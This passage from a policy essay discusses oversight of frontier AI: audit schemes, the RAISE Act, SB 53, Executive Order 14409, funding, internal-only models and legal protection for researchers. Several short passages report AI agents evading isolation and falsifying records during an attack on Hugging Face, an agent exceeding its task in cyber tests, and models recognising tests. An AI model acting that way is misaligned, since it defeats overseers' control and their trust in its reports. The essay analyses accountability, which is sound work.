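A private evaluator with good mathematicians might have been able to check the weaknesses, but it would not have known which military networks relied on the affected algorithms, and it could not have told their operators what to do. Publishing the evidence would have helped attackers, so the public needed confirmation from someone independent of both companies who could examine it in private. Readers still have to trust the agencies' conclusion, but the agencies had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in systems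 that their own governments use.

The governments learned of the weaknesses only when the companies chose to disclose them. Executive Order 14409 would not have required either company to do so.

Authorities with legal powers can demand evidence that a company would rather not share. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, the state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on this claim.

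METR's investigators did not assess those safeguards, and OpenAI could limit what they saw. If the case goes ahead, California can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce documents and its employees to testify under oath. That could reveal more than a voluntary investigation, but it comes after the harm and may take years. The public may also see little of the evidence if the parties settle or a judge agrees to seal it.

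Unlike a developer or a private evaluator, a public authority can have a mandate to decide how much risk people should accept. American governments have barely used that mandate for frontier AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers set their own thresholds. Under the RAISE Act, the attorney general can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, making misleading statements, or failing to publish or report what the law requires, but not for setting a threshold too high.

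### Staff, money and politics

Under the EU Code, evaluators can qualify by, for example, having a relevant doctorate, having worked in the field for three years or having designed a widely used test. Frontier developers also want to hire people with this background and can usually pay them more than a government can. Authorities can hire private evaluators instead, but many of them already work with the developers.

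According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the state agency estimated that an earlier version of the auditor scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That would cover enrolling auditors and handling complaints about them, but not testing models. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, $5 million would buy eight to 16 limited audits of a frontier developer.

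New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of its new oversight office. This should make the office's budget more secure than one that legislators can cut every year. Carrying out Executive Order 14409 depends on funding from Congress.

The order also shows how quickly policy can change. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by a lobbying firm, describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign. Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, had reportedly raised concerns. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the final order the latest in a series on AI and cybersecurity. A later president could revoke it without Congress, so an agency hiring specialists for several years can't be sure the work will last.

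### Models that a company uses only internally

Many legal duties begin when a company releases a model. In New York, a developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a new model available to others. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would not have needed a report, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

The RAISE Act deals with part of this problem by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state will therefore learn about some dangers that never appear in a public report, but it will receive only the company's own account, and the law gives the state no right to test the model. Three months is also a long time compared with the Hugging Face attack, which the agents carried out within days.

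Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. Three of its four categories require a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably have to fit the fourth category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents evaded their isolation and falsified some records, but a company could dispute whether such conduct meets every part of the fourth category.

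### Legal protection for independent researchers

Anyone can test a public AI product without a contract, but doing so may be legally risky. The developer could close the account of a researcher who tries to make its model misbehave, or sue the researcher for breaching its terms of service. A safe harbour is a promise, in law or company policy, not to punish people who do such research in good faith and follow certain rules.

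Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on a workshop where many speakers called for safe harbours. Harley Geiger, of the Hacking Policy Council, said that existing protections cover security testing and that the law should explicitly cover research on other AI risks, such as discrimination and harmful outputs. Otherwise, the law might protect a researcher who showed that a chatbot leaked passwords but not one who showed that it gave worse advice to women. Geiger also said that real examples of research abandoned for legal reasons would help persuade lawmakers.

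Executive Order 14409 could make some researchers more nervous. It tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers illegally, and it has no exemption for research. Someone who tests only their own systems has little to fear, but an AI agent can go beyond its task, as happened during AISI's cyber tests. A government institute is likely to survive such an accident, but a graduate student working alone might decide not to run the test.

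Researchers also need somewhere to report the flaws they find. At the same workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind pointed out that a flaw in a model can affect every business that builds on it, and that it was unclear whom a researcher should tell. New York's office will accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but most flaws will not meet that threshold.

### Whether audits should be compulsory yet

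CalMatters cites a survey in which about three quarters of Californians wanted the government to require tests of advanced models. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. This support does not show that current tests are good enough to write into law.

Opponents of compulsory audits can point out that there is no agreement on what counts as a safe result. A law that required particular tests could keep companies using those tests long after models had learned to recognise them. If the law required audits without saying what they should contain, companies could choose the easiest ones. Requiring audits also does not guarantee that they will be reliable, as Gujarat's compulsory audits showed.

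A sudden requirement could also create more work than qualified evaluators can do. Companies would then hire less qualified ones, whose reports the public might take as proof of safety.

Another danger is that the law gives a certificate too much weight. An early version of SB 813, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. An injured person would have had to overcome that presumption. The final law treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence, which is much safer while a certificate might rest on a test that missed the problem.

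Supporters of compulsory audits reasonably reply that companies already make release decisions using the same immature science. Delaying outside checks would leave companies making those decisions as the sole judges of weak evidence. Evaluators also need access to unreleased models and internal records to develop better methods, and many will not get it unless the law requires it.

Some checks don't depend on a mature science of AI risk. An auditor can establish whether a company released the version it tested, followed its own approval procedure and fixed a flaw it had promised to fix. These checks would not prove that a model was safe, but they would expose some ways a company could mislead the public about it.

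Waiting also has a drawback when models improve this fast. If Anthropic kept up the doubled pace that METR estimated, then between December 2026 and January 2029, when California's auditor register opens, it would make as much progress as it would have made in more than four years at its earlier pace.

The stronger case is therefore for requiring access and factual checks now, and waiting to certify safety until the tests can support it. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the law should also stop companies from choosing their own auditors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CalMatters that evaluators were being careful because "we want them to let us back in". Evaluators would have less reason to worry about that if a public authority appointed them and the company could not exclude them.
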